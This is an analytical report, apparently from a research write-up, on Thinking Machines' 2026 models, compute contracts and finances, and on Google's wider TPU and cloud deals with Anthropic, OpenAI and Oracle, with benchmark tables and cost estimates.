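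Nvidia's GPUs still led when they used 4-bit numbers, at some loss of quality. GB300 racks also delivered about 30 per cent better performance per dollar at medium response times when separate groups of GPUs processed prompts and generated answers. Google's software for outside customers was not yet fully optimized for that arrangement. TPU 8i can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and Ibarra and colleagues expect it to compete with Vera Rubin but had no results for it.

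## May to December 2026: what Thinking Machines built and how it paid

When Thinking Machines signed the Google contract in April, its only product was Tinker. Over the next seven months it presented five models of its own, all mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

| Model | Date | Weights, total / used per token | Licence | Smallest hardware listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
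| TML-Interaction-Small | 11 May | 276 billion / not stated | None, partners only | Not stated |
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion / 41 billion | Apache 2.0 | Four B300 GPUs |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion / 12 billion | Apache 2.0 | One B300 GPU |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion / 17 billion | Closed at first, Apache 2.0 promised | Not stated |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion / 3.4 billion | Apache 2.0 | A Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory |

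Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell a model without paying its maker.

### Interaction models

TML-Interaction-Small is a model for live conversation. PixelMind AI's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Unveils TML-Interaction-Small* explains that the model processes conversation in slices of 200 milliseconds, so it can listen, watch and speak at the same time. Most voice assistants wait for the user to stop talking before they work out an answer. The model also keeps track of time. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the example of a laboratory worker who asks for an alert if a chemical reaction takes longer than the last one.

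The lab said the model responded in less than 0.4 seconds on the FD-bench test. Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-live took 0.57 seconds and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 took 1.18, according to *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions*. Only selected partners could use the preview, and the lab planned a public release for later in the year. Such a model is probably expensive to serve, because a ten-minute call has 3,000 slices and the machines have to be ready for each one even when nobody is talking.

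### Inkling

Inkling, the lab's first general-purpose model, takes in text, images and audio and writes text. The lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the model is not the strongest available, even among open ones, and recommends it as a starting point for fine-tuning. As a demonstration, staff asked Inkling to fine-tune itself on Tinker so that it would never use the letter "e". The model wrote the training job, generated the examples, ran the job and tested the result.

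The table compares Inkling and Inkling-Small with two open Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and two closed American ones. The scores are percentages from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 29.7 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 29.4 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
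| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 77.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 95.0 | 82.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8 | 64.7 | 82.7 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8 | 82.2 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9 | 20.6 | 38.1 | 36.9 | 68.3 | 71.6 |

Inkling was well behind the best closed models on most of these tests and behind GLM 5.2 on three of the five. Raschka, who writes about model design, puts Inkling and GLM 5.2 in the same general size class, so size doesn't explain the gap. Inkling did better at following instructions, beating both closed models in the table. It also accepts audio, which is unusual for an open model. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* calls it the first open model of about a trillion weights to take in text, images and audio directly and handle a million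 tokens at once.

Axios reported that the lab used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. Inkling performed about as well as Kimi K2.5 on expert questions and software repairs and much better on command-line tasks, so it did more than copy that model. Other details about the data are hard to find. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he expects from American labs and saw almost nothing of interest in the document about training data.

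### Whose machines trained it

Nvidia said in a post copied by the news aggregator traeai that Thinking Machines had trained Inkling on GB300 NVL72 racks. The lab has not said who owned the racks, but they were probably Google's, with odds of perhaps three to one. Google is the only company known to have rented GB300s to the lab before Inkling's release. The lab had tested Google's GB300s by April, and its contract with Google covers frontier model training. But CoreWeave and other providers also rent out GB300s, and Nvidia, which had just invested in the lab, rents capacity from some of them.

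Training may well have begun before the April contract. TML-Interaction-Small and Inkling-Small both have 276 billion weights, so the lab may have built them on the same pretrained model. If so, that model existed by 11 May, and the lab says it began training Inkling-Small after Inkling. The lab could still have used Google's machines for an early start, because it had been a customer since 2025 and Google had offered GB300s since October of that year.

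### What the final training run cost

The usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives a rough cost for Inkling's pretraining, the main run over all 45 trillion tokens. Only the 41 billion weights that work on each token count:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

A GB300 GPU running at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed does one quadrillion operations a second, so the run takes about 3.1 million GPU-hours. At $5 per GPU-hour, that costs about $15 million.

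Each of these assumptions could be off by a factor of about two. If the GPUs ran at only 20 per cent of their rated speed, which is possible for a mixture-of-experts model, and the lab paid $10.50 an hour, the run cost about $65 million. If the lab trained with 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent of the GPUs' faster rated speed for that format and paid $3 an hour, the run cost less than $5 million.

The estimate also helps explain Inkling's test results. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released almost a year earlier, took more than five times as much computation.

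At $5 per GPU-hour, $3 billion would rent 22,800 GPUs for three years. A cluster of that size could finish the run in less than six days, while 2,000 GPUs would take about 64 days. If the lab used 2,000 GPUs and then spent a month on post-training and safety tests, it would have had to start the run by about 12 April to release Inkling on 15 July.

### What the rest of the contract pays for

At $1 billion a year, the lab would pay for enough computing to repeat Inkling's pretraining 65 times a year. The other four models probably each cost less to train than Inkling, because they use fewer weights per token. If the lab trained Inkling-Small and both Inkling 2 models on 45 trillion tokens each, the final runs for those three models and Inkling would cost less than $30 million in total.

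Reinforcement learning adds to this, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose the lab generated 30 million rollouts for Inkling, each 30,000 tokens long, about the typical length in Yao and He's software experiment. That would be 900 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the pretraining data. GPUs are much less efficient at generating text than at training. If they reach only a tenth of their training speed, generating the rollouts would take about 205,000 GPU-hours and training on them another 62,000. The total cost would be about $1.3 million, or several times that if many GPUs sit idle while slow rollouts finish.

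Final runs are therefore a small part of what a contract of this size can pay for. Before each one, a lab tests data mixtures, model designs and learning rates in many smaller runs, and some large runs fail. Tinker also needs machines that are ready whenever customers send work. Axios reported in July that the lab was already training more powerful successors to Inkling. A successor that used four times as many weights per token and learned from four times as many tokens would cost 16 times as much to pretrain, or about $250 million.

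### Inkling-Small

Two weeks after Inkling, the lab released Inkling-Small, which has about a quarter as many weights but did better on several tests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) attributes this partly to the later start, which allowed time to improve the data and the training method. The lab also used on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, here Inkling, gives to each token. It then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks for two more weeks.

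Inkling-Small is much cheaper to run. On GDPval, a test of professional office tasks, it wrote about 23,000 tokens per task compared with Inkling's 28,600. At two operations per weight used, that comes to:

Inkling-Small: 2 × 12 billion × 23,000 ≈ 0.55 quadrillion operations

Inkling: 2 × 41 billion × 28,600 ≈ 2.3 quadrillion operations

It needed less than a quarter of the computation and still scored slightly higher. But its score on short factual questions was less than half of Inkling's, probably because a smaller model has less room to store facts.

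The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Inkling-Small 40 points on its Intelligence Index, one fewer than Inkling. It found that no open model of the same size or smaller scored higher, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of almost the same size, also scored 40, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna scored 49.

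mtslive, in *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, had already taken the preview of the small model as a sign that the lab would continue to improve faster than the leading companies. Part of that speed may come from starting late. A lab that is behind can learn from better models' output and published methods, and this help shrinks as it catches up.

### The second generation

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) presents a model that the lab trained on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. For many of these tasks, an AI grader judged both the model's approach and whether its program passed the tests. The lab also tried early versions on OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha.

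Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the Intelligence Index, which the lab says far surpasses its earlier models. Inkling had scored 41, so Artificial Analysis must have moved to a harder version of the index.

The coding scores are easier to compare. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Inkling 2 Small scored 72.1 per cent, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 77.0 but ahead of Kimi K3 at 68.5. In another test, models had ten hours to speed up 69 GPU programs. Inkling 2 Small solved about 54 on average, compared with 63 for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Opus 5.5. By then, the lab's model was competitive with the best open models of this kind but still behind the closed ones.

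At first, customers could use Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker. The lab planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety tests. It is unclear whether the lab met that date.

Inkling 2 Mini can run on a laptop, and Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reports that it leads at coding. That lead is over other small models, since the lab's model card compares it with four open models of similar size. The model has 24 layers, and every token passes through the middle 12 three times, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). Each token goes through 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layers, but the computer stores only 24. The lab says each extra pass is worth about a billion more active weights, so the model behaves as if it used 5.4 billion per token instead of 3.4 billion. Looping saves memory but not computation, which suits a laptop that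 can hold only a small model.

Anyone who downloads the Mini can run it without paying Thinking Machines or using Google's machines. The lab earns money from its open models mainly if users adapt them on Tinker.

### The Crusoe contract

Crusoe announced its $65-million-a-year inference contract with the lab on 23 September. ServerNews reports that the lab will use the service for its Inkling models, for GLM 5.2 and 5.3, and for its own fine-tuned models. Crusoe runs the machines, guarantees a level of service and works to make the models run faster. The companies are also considering using the service to produce synthetic data, which is text that models write for training other models.

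The hardware is a dedicated cluster of Nvidia B200 servers, mostly in Crusoe's small one-megawatt "Spark" data centres, according to 金融界's *Crusoe与Thinking Machines签6500万美元年度算力合同* (2026). If the lab paid $6 per GPU-hour, roughly the market price that month, $65 million would rent about 1,240 GPUs for a year. At 2 kilowatts each, they would fill two or three such sites. The actual number of GPUs may be lower because Crusoe also charges for its engineers' work.

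Machine Herald's *Thinking Machines Lab Signs Multibillion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal for GB300 Compute* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, had already called the Google contract non-exclusive. The Crusoe contract shows that the lab can run its models without Google's network and management software.

But the Crusoe contract is too small to show that the lab has become much less dependent on Google. If the Google contract costs $1 billion a year, Crusoe's adds 6.5 per cent. If Google's is worth only $1 billion over five years, Crusoe's is almost a third as large. In either case, the Crusoe contract covers no training, which is harder to move. Crusoe may be the more dependent of the two companies, since its managed inference contracts passed $100 million a year with this deal and Thinking Machines may account for more than half of them.

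### The 2026 funding round

Thinking Machines tried to raise money at a valuation of more than $50 billion in late 2025, but the talks broke down. On 3 September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported new talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. The first version of the article put the amount to be raised at $1 billion or more, a figure many other outlets repeated. The Information then revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with Accel leading the round and Nvidia supplying about half.

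Dina traces the details to Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors. The firm owns shares in the lab, so it should know the plans, but it also benefits when the lab's valuation rises.

On 9 November, Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that the lab was close to raising $5 billion. The valuation would be $40 billion before the investment and $45 billion after it, so the new investors would own about 11 per cent. The article names Accel as the lead investor but does not mention Nvidia's share.

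Neither the lab nor its investors had announced the round by early December, so it had probably not closed, though private companies sometimes announce a round weeks after they receive the money. Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile recent enough to cover the release of Inkling 2 Small, lists $2 billion raised in total. This is weak evidence that the round had not closed, because the total also leaves out Nvidia's undisclosed investment from March.

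### Can the lab pay?

In September the lab had at least a few hundred million dollars in annualized revenue, according to The Information's report as summarized in PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*. For a rough calculation, take $300 million, a $3 billion Google contract spread evenly over three years, and 120 employees who cost $1 million each. The yearly shortfall is then

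$1,000 million + $65 million + $120 million − $300 million = $885 million.

A $5 billion round would cover this shortfall for more than five years, which is longer than the contract. With a $9 billion contract, the shortfall would be almost $2.9 billion a year, and the money would last about 21 months. To cover its costs, the lab would have to grow its revenue about fourfold in the first case and more than tenfold in the second. Anthropic more than tripled its revenue in a few months of 2026, but few companies grow that fast.

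Tinker's prices support the optimistic view. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists a price of $1.50 per million tokens for training that model on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. LoRA takes about four operations per active weight per token, so a million tokens need 4 × 17 billion × 1 million = 68 quadrillion operations. A GPU working at 40 per cent of its rated speed would take 68 seconds, costing about 9 cents at $5 an hour. Even at a tenth of that speed, the cost would be 94 cents. Tinker could therefore be quite profitable if customers keep the machines busy.

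The problem is finding enough customers. To cover the first case's yearly costs of $1.2 billion with training fees alone, the lab would have to sell about 790 trillion tokens of training a year, more than 17 times the data it used to pretrain Inkling. Tinker's fees for generating text would reduce that number. But customers can download what they train and run it elsewhere, and Google now sells a competing service.

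There are some signs of weak demand. The inference provider Doubleword retired its version of Inkling on 30 October, after about three months, and recommends Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as a replacement in *Inkling-NVFP4*. One provider's decision is weak evidence, since Inkling-Small had made the larger model a poor choice for many uses, but Doubleword did not send its customers to Inkling-Small. The lab has also had trouble keeping people. About a third of the founding team had left by May, according to Realiteti.

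Investors seem less worried, since a $40 billion valuation is more than 130 times annual revenue of $300 million. Park, on the news site Forkast, instead calls it a "repricing" after the lab failed to raise money at $50 billion to $60 billion. Both readings are reasonable, because the valuation is lower than the lab wanted but more than three times what investors accepted in 2025. If Nvidia does supply half the money, though, the valuation is weaker evidence of what independent investors think, for the reasons critics of circular financing give.

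The Google contract looks affordable if the round closes and its value is not near the top of the reported range. Without new money, the lab would have to rely on what remains of its $2 billion seed round and Nvidia's March investment, and it has not published its cash balance.

The gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems is much harder to pay for. Renting a gigawatt of the older GB300 racks at $5 per GPU-hour would cost about $22 billion a year, so $5 billion would last less than three months. Thinking Machines will probably pay for the new systems in stages as they arrive, but it would need far more revenue, or several more funding rounds, to use the full gigawatt.

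## May to December 2026: Google's other AI customers and the spread of TPUs

After the Thinking Machines contract, two more young AI labs announced agreements with Google Cloud in 2026. A third lab, partly owned by Alphabet, took money from Nvidia and chose Nvidia's chips. All three labs wanted GPUs, and only one of the two new Google customers was also using TPUs. The big new TPU orders came from much larger companies, and most of those orders became public in one week of October.

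### Ineffable Intelligence, Mirendil and Safe Superintelligence

Ineffable Intelligence announced its agreement at Google's London summit on 16 June. Its founder, David Silver, led the team that built AlphaGo, which defeated a world champion at Go. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the lab has no product and wants to build an AI that learns from its own experience, which Silver says takes very large-scale computing. The lab chose Vera Rubin GPUs and had the first of Google's machines running by July. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the lab an "anti-LLM" developer that plans to build "superlearners" with reinforcement learning. Such a lab needs little existing text, but it uses much of its computing to run its models and generate the experience they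 learn from.

Silver preferred GPUs to TPUs, even though he had spent more than a decade at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and Google trains Gemini on TPUs. His reason is unclear, but GPUs would make it easier for his lab to change clouds later.

Mirendil, which builds AI systems to speed up AI research, signed up in August to use both Google's TPUs and Nvidia chips. Google said the lab wanted to match each job to the more suitable chip over time and could get computing power quickly, according to *Mirendil taps Google Cloud AI hypercomputer for research* (Tarre, 2026). Mirendil's chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, mentioned only "scale and flexibility". The lab was already running a cluster of TPU v5p chips and expected to add Nvidia machines later. Google introduced the v5p in 2023, so Mirendil was probably taking what was available, which suggests that speed was the more important reason.

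Alphabet is an investor in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the lab that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024. In April 2025 Reuters reported that SSI was mainly using TPUs. But on 27 July 2026 SSI announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia that would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). The lab will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Sutskever said its research was now worth scaling up and called the decision "our big bet on the Vera Rubin platform", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It is unclear whether SSI still uses TPUs, or whose data centres will hold the new machines.

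| Company | Date in 2026 | Agreement with | Chips | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 22 April | Google | Nvidia GB300 | Single-digit billions, reported |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 16 June | Google | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Not announced |
| Safe Superintelligence | 27 July | Nvidia | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Multiple billions, reported |
| Mirendil | August | Google | TPU v5p, with Nvidia systems to follow | Not announced |

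Google would probably have lost Thinking Machines and Ineffable if it had offered only TPUs. That is fairly good evidence that renting out Nvidia's chips brings in new labs, but only Mirendil chose both TPUs and Nvidia chips. The table also omits every lab that considered Google and went elsewhere, because companies don't announce contracts they lose. SSI turned to Nvidia even though it had used TPUs and Alphabet owned part of it.

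### OpenAI and Oracle turn to TPUs

In late October, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reported the same. Each relied on one unnamed person, possibly the same one. The terms were not final, and both companies declined to comment. Parekh points out that OpenAI had advertised for an engineer to lead work on making its best models run well on TPUs, for both training and inference, which gives the reports some support.

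Buying TPUs would be a change for OpenAI, which said in June 2025 that it was testing them but had no plans to use them at scale. In August 2026, Jensen Huang put OpenAI's existing and planned Nvidia systems at about 12 gigawatts by 2030, according to *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Even a full gigawatt of TPUs would be a modest addition to that, so a purchase would not mean that OpenAI was leaving Nvidia. OpenAI is also about to start using its own chip, Jalapeno, which it developed with Broadcom. Richard Ho, who heads its chip team, used to work on TPUs at Google.

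OpenAI may also want a stronger position in negotiations. Parekh recalls that after OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, it made a new deal with Nvidia and then played down its interest in Google's chips. The same could happen again before OpenAI signs anything.

Oracle's plan is firmer because the company announced it. From 2027 Oracle will rent out both of Google's eighth-generation TPUs, the 8t and the 8i, and will be the first large cloud provider apart from Google to do so. Mahesh Thiagarajan, who runs Oracle's cloud infrastructure, said that different AI jobs need different computing and that customers could now choose the best combination of performance and cost for each one. Google makes almost the same argument for offering two kinds of chip. Oracle's plan is also a change from the spring, when three smaller providers said they had no plans to offer TPUs soon.

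Parekh writes that The Information reported that Oracle is buying the chips for large customers it shares with Google. Those customers are unnamed, but Oracle already runs the Abilene data centre for OpenAI. If OpenAI is one of them, the two October stories may describe some of the same chips, and counting both in full would overstate the new demand.

### Anthropic's filing

The largest figures came from Anthropic, which on 26 October filed the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its share sale. News reports soon put its TPU-related commitments at roughly $400 billion. That total has three parts, some much firmer than others. The table uses the Google Cloud figure from the amended filing of 2 November.

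| Part | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU systems leased through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Lease payments |
| Google Cloud | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum spending, not necessarily on TPUs |
| Further TPU capacity from Google and other providers | $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic's estimate |

The sum is $407.5 billion to $432.5 billion. But Anthropic does not state how much of its Google Cloud spending will go on TPUs, and that contract could also cover storage, ordinary processors or Nvidia's GPUs. The estimate for later years depends on prices, how much capacity the suppliers deliver and whether they meet certain conditions, according to Zinner. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of contractual obligations. Only the Broadcom leases are both a contractual obligation and entirely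 for TPUs.

Parekh calculated that TPUs account for about half of Anthropic's commitments, which he put at close to $800 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gives a similar total for its TPU and GPU contracts. A week later Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports. If this total also leaves out the estimate for later years, adding the estimate to both sides gives

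407.5 ÷ (895.4 + 125) ≈ 40 per cent

at the low end of the range, and 41 per cent at the high end. These may not be the last figures either, since the company filed Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

Even on the smallest reading of the filing, Anthropic is by far the largest known outside user of TPUs. In April Huang had dismissed the growth in TPUs as entirely due to Anthropic, and the filing suggests that he exaggerated but was partly right. Business from OpenAI and Oracle would weaken his claim, but in early December OpenAI had no announced contract and Oracle's service had not started.

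### Google Cloud's results

Google Cloud's revenue reached $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, which raised its operating margin from about 24 per cent to about 36 per cent.

Google also began selling TPUs directly to some customers in 2026, and Alphabet said that these sales contributed meaningfully to the cloud division's growth, without giving a number. Google records revenue from sales much sooner than revenue from rentals. If it sells chips for $1 billion, it can normally record the whole sum when it delivers them. If it rents the same chips out for $1.5 billion over five years, it records only $75 million a quarter. Many chip sales in one year therefore raise that year's growth, but Google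 has to find new buyers the next year to sustain it.

The backlog rose from $514 billion at the end of June to $567.7 billion at the end of September, after a similar increase in the previous quarter.

Google must have signed new contracts worth more than these increases, because the backlog shrinks as Google delivers what it has already sold. If half of the third quarter's cloud revenue came from the backlog, Google needed about $69 billion of new contracts to raise the backlog by $53.7 billion. But the September figure includes $16.8 billion from a joint venture. If the June figure had no such item, the rest of the backlog grew by only about $37 billion.

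To deliver all this, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. It expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. Its free cash flow, the cash left over after such spending, was minus $9.1 billion, according to Gerut. Investors were unhappy about the cost, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 10 per cent after the results. Rijo also found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, some running past 2031. If these are mostly payments that Alphabet owes to others, they total nearly twice what its customers have committed to pay it.

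Thomas Kurian called demand extraordinary and said it came from AI labs, financial companies and other businesses, and Sundar Pichai spoke of "strong demand for our TPU systems across a wide range of customers". Anthropic's accounts are better evidence of a shortage, since sellers tend to talk like this in any market. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure. It says short-term computing costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts, so presumably its long-term suppliers, including Google, could not deliver enough in time.

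Anthropic did not disclose how much extra it paid for short-term capacity. If the premium was 50 per cent, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion in the quarter instead of a loss of $567 million.

### Anthropic's share and Thinking Machines' share

If the Thinking Machines contract is worth $3 billion, it equals about nine days of Google Cloud's revenue and about 0.5 per cent of the backlog, and Anthropic's minimum is 40 times as large. Losing the smaller contract would hardly affect Google's accounts.

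Anthropic's minimum equals about a fifth of the September backlog, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic had already spent some of it by then and added to the commitment in October. The true share could be larger. An earlier report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, or 35 per cent of the September total, but Zinner could not tell whether that figure covered the same agreements. Google may also have included in the backlog part of the capacity it will supply from 2028, though it probably has not if the amount is still as unsettled as Anthropic's estimate suggests.

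Other AI companies' share of Google's backlog is unknown. In July, capefearadvisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Google's accounts include its Anthropic contract only in the total backlog. Outsiders can now estimate the size of that contract because Anthropic wants to sell shares to the public and had to describe its contracts. OpenAI's rentals from Google could be a large or small part of the rest.

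Anthropic looks able to pay its suppliers for at least the next year. Sean reports that $69.8 billion of its commitments to all suppliers fall due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its ability to pay later bills depends on further growth, and Kahn warns that most of its customers can leave at short notice.

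If Anthropic stopped paying, Google would lose an average of about $16.5 billion a year, or 13 per cent of its cloud division's current revenue. Google's shares in Anthropic would lose much of their value at the same time. Google would need other customers for a very large number of TPUs. Finding them would have been difficult in April, when few other companies had software ready for TPUs. If OpenAI and Oracle's customers adapt their programs to TPUs, Google will have more potential customers, so the October plans make its backlog somewhat safer even if they add little revenue at first.

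### Why labs choose Google

Availability explains more of these deals than any other factor. Thinking Machines needed machines in 2026, before its Vera Rubin systems arrived, and Mirendil began on an old TPU. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it was ordering more TPUs "to keep pace with our unprecedented growth". It also has contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and since it rents from nearly every large seller, it is probably looking for capacity wherever it can find it. But availability does not explain why a lab picks Google when other sellers also have machines. CoreWeave, for example, also rented out GB300s, although it had little to spare in early 2026.

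A new lab usually wants Nvidia's GPUs because it already has software for them. Large labs such as Anthropic use several kinds of chip but can get them from different providers. A lab could, for example, rent TPUs from Google and GPUs from CoreWeave. The advantage of renting both from Google is convenience. Mirendil, for instance, uses a single system to manage its two kinds of cluster.

Price is a good explanation for large TPU orders but not for the Thinking Machines contract. 财联社 attributes the growing interest in TPUs to companies' search for cheaper chips. In SemiAnalysis' tests, Ironwood's cost per token was about 18 per cent lower than that of Nvidia's B200, a saving that would pay for a great deal of reprogramming on a very large order. But Thinking Machines rents Nvidia's chips, on which Google has no such advantage over other clouds. Google may still have offered it a good price,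 but neither company has published the terms.

Google's investments probably helped it win Anthropic's business. In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Zinner, and the two companies signed their large cloud contract the same month. Google also offered up to $20 billion more through 2030, on conditions that include revenue targets. Anthropic had drawn none of that by the end of June. Even if Anthropic received all $30 billion and spent it all at Google, the money would cover only a quarter of its minimum payments to Google Cloud.

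Supplier credit may matter as much as share purchases. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom offers Anthropic $42 billion in notes, at 9 per cent interest, to pay the rent on its chips. The interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash as it accrues. If Anthropic drew the whole sum at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. The credit is expensive, but it lets Anthropic use the chips now and pay much of the rent later.

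SSI announced Nvidia's investment and its own move to Nvidia's Vera Rubin together, the clearest case among the young labs of an investment that came with a choice of chips. Alphabet already held a stake in SSI, which suggests that a shareholding alone does little to keep a lab on TPUs. Google is not known to own any of Thinking Machines.

### Google as supplier and competitor

Most of these labs compete with Google. Pichai said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, and Google needs chips to serve those users and train its next model. During a shortage, a customer has reason to worry that Google will supply itself first, especially just before an important release, when both need the most computing power.

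Kurian replied for Google in April that a sale to a rival lab is no loss for Gemini, and the company has continued to act on that view. Parekh notes that OpenAI announced in October that its models would also be available through Google Cloud, so Google now sells access to Gemini's best-known competitor.

The reply is more convincing now that the cloud division earns so much. In the third quarter the division produced 27 per cent of Alphabet's operating income, and its revenue grew about four times as fast as Alphabet's overall. If Google took chips from paying customers, it would give up some of its fastest-growing business.

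Large contracts protect customers further. Google would lose money if it delivered late to Anthropic, and could lose the contract if the failure were bad enough. But Google can favour itself without breaking any contract by keeping most of a new chip generation for Gemini during the first months and promising customers only what is left. Anthropic has the money to look for replacements elsewhere, as its short-term spending shows, but a smaller customer might have to wait.

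Thinking Machines is less exposed than Anthropic in one respect, because Google builds Gemini mainly on TPUs and so has less use for GB300 racks itself and more reason to rent them out. The lab still competes with Gemini for electricity and data centre space, and its Tinker service competes with Google's new reinforcement-learning service. But Google would gain little from putting pressure on the lab by withholding GPUs it had bought to rent out.

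When Google sells its chips outright, the conflict is over the supply of new ones. Google cannot reassign a TPU in Oracle's data centre, and Oracle has to secure the electricity for it. But Google decides how many of the limited supply of new TPUs to sell and how many to keep. Oracle, and OpenAI if it buys TPUs, would depend on that decision with every new generation.
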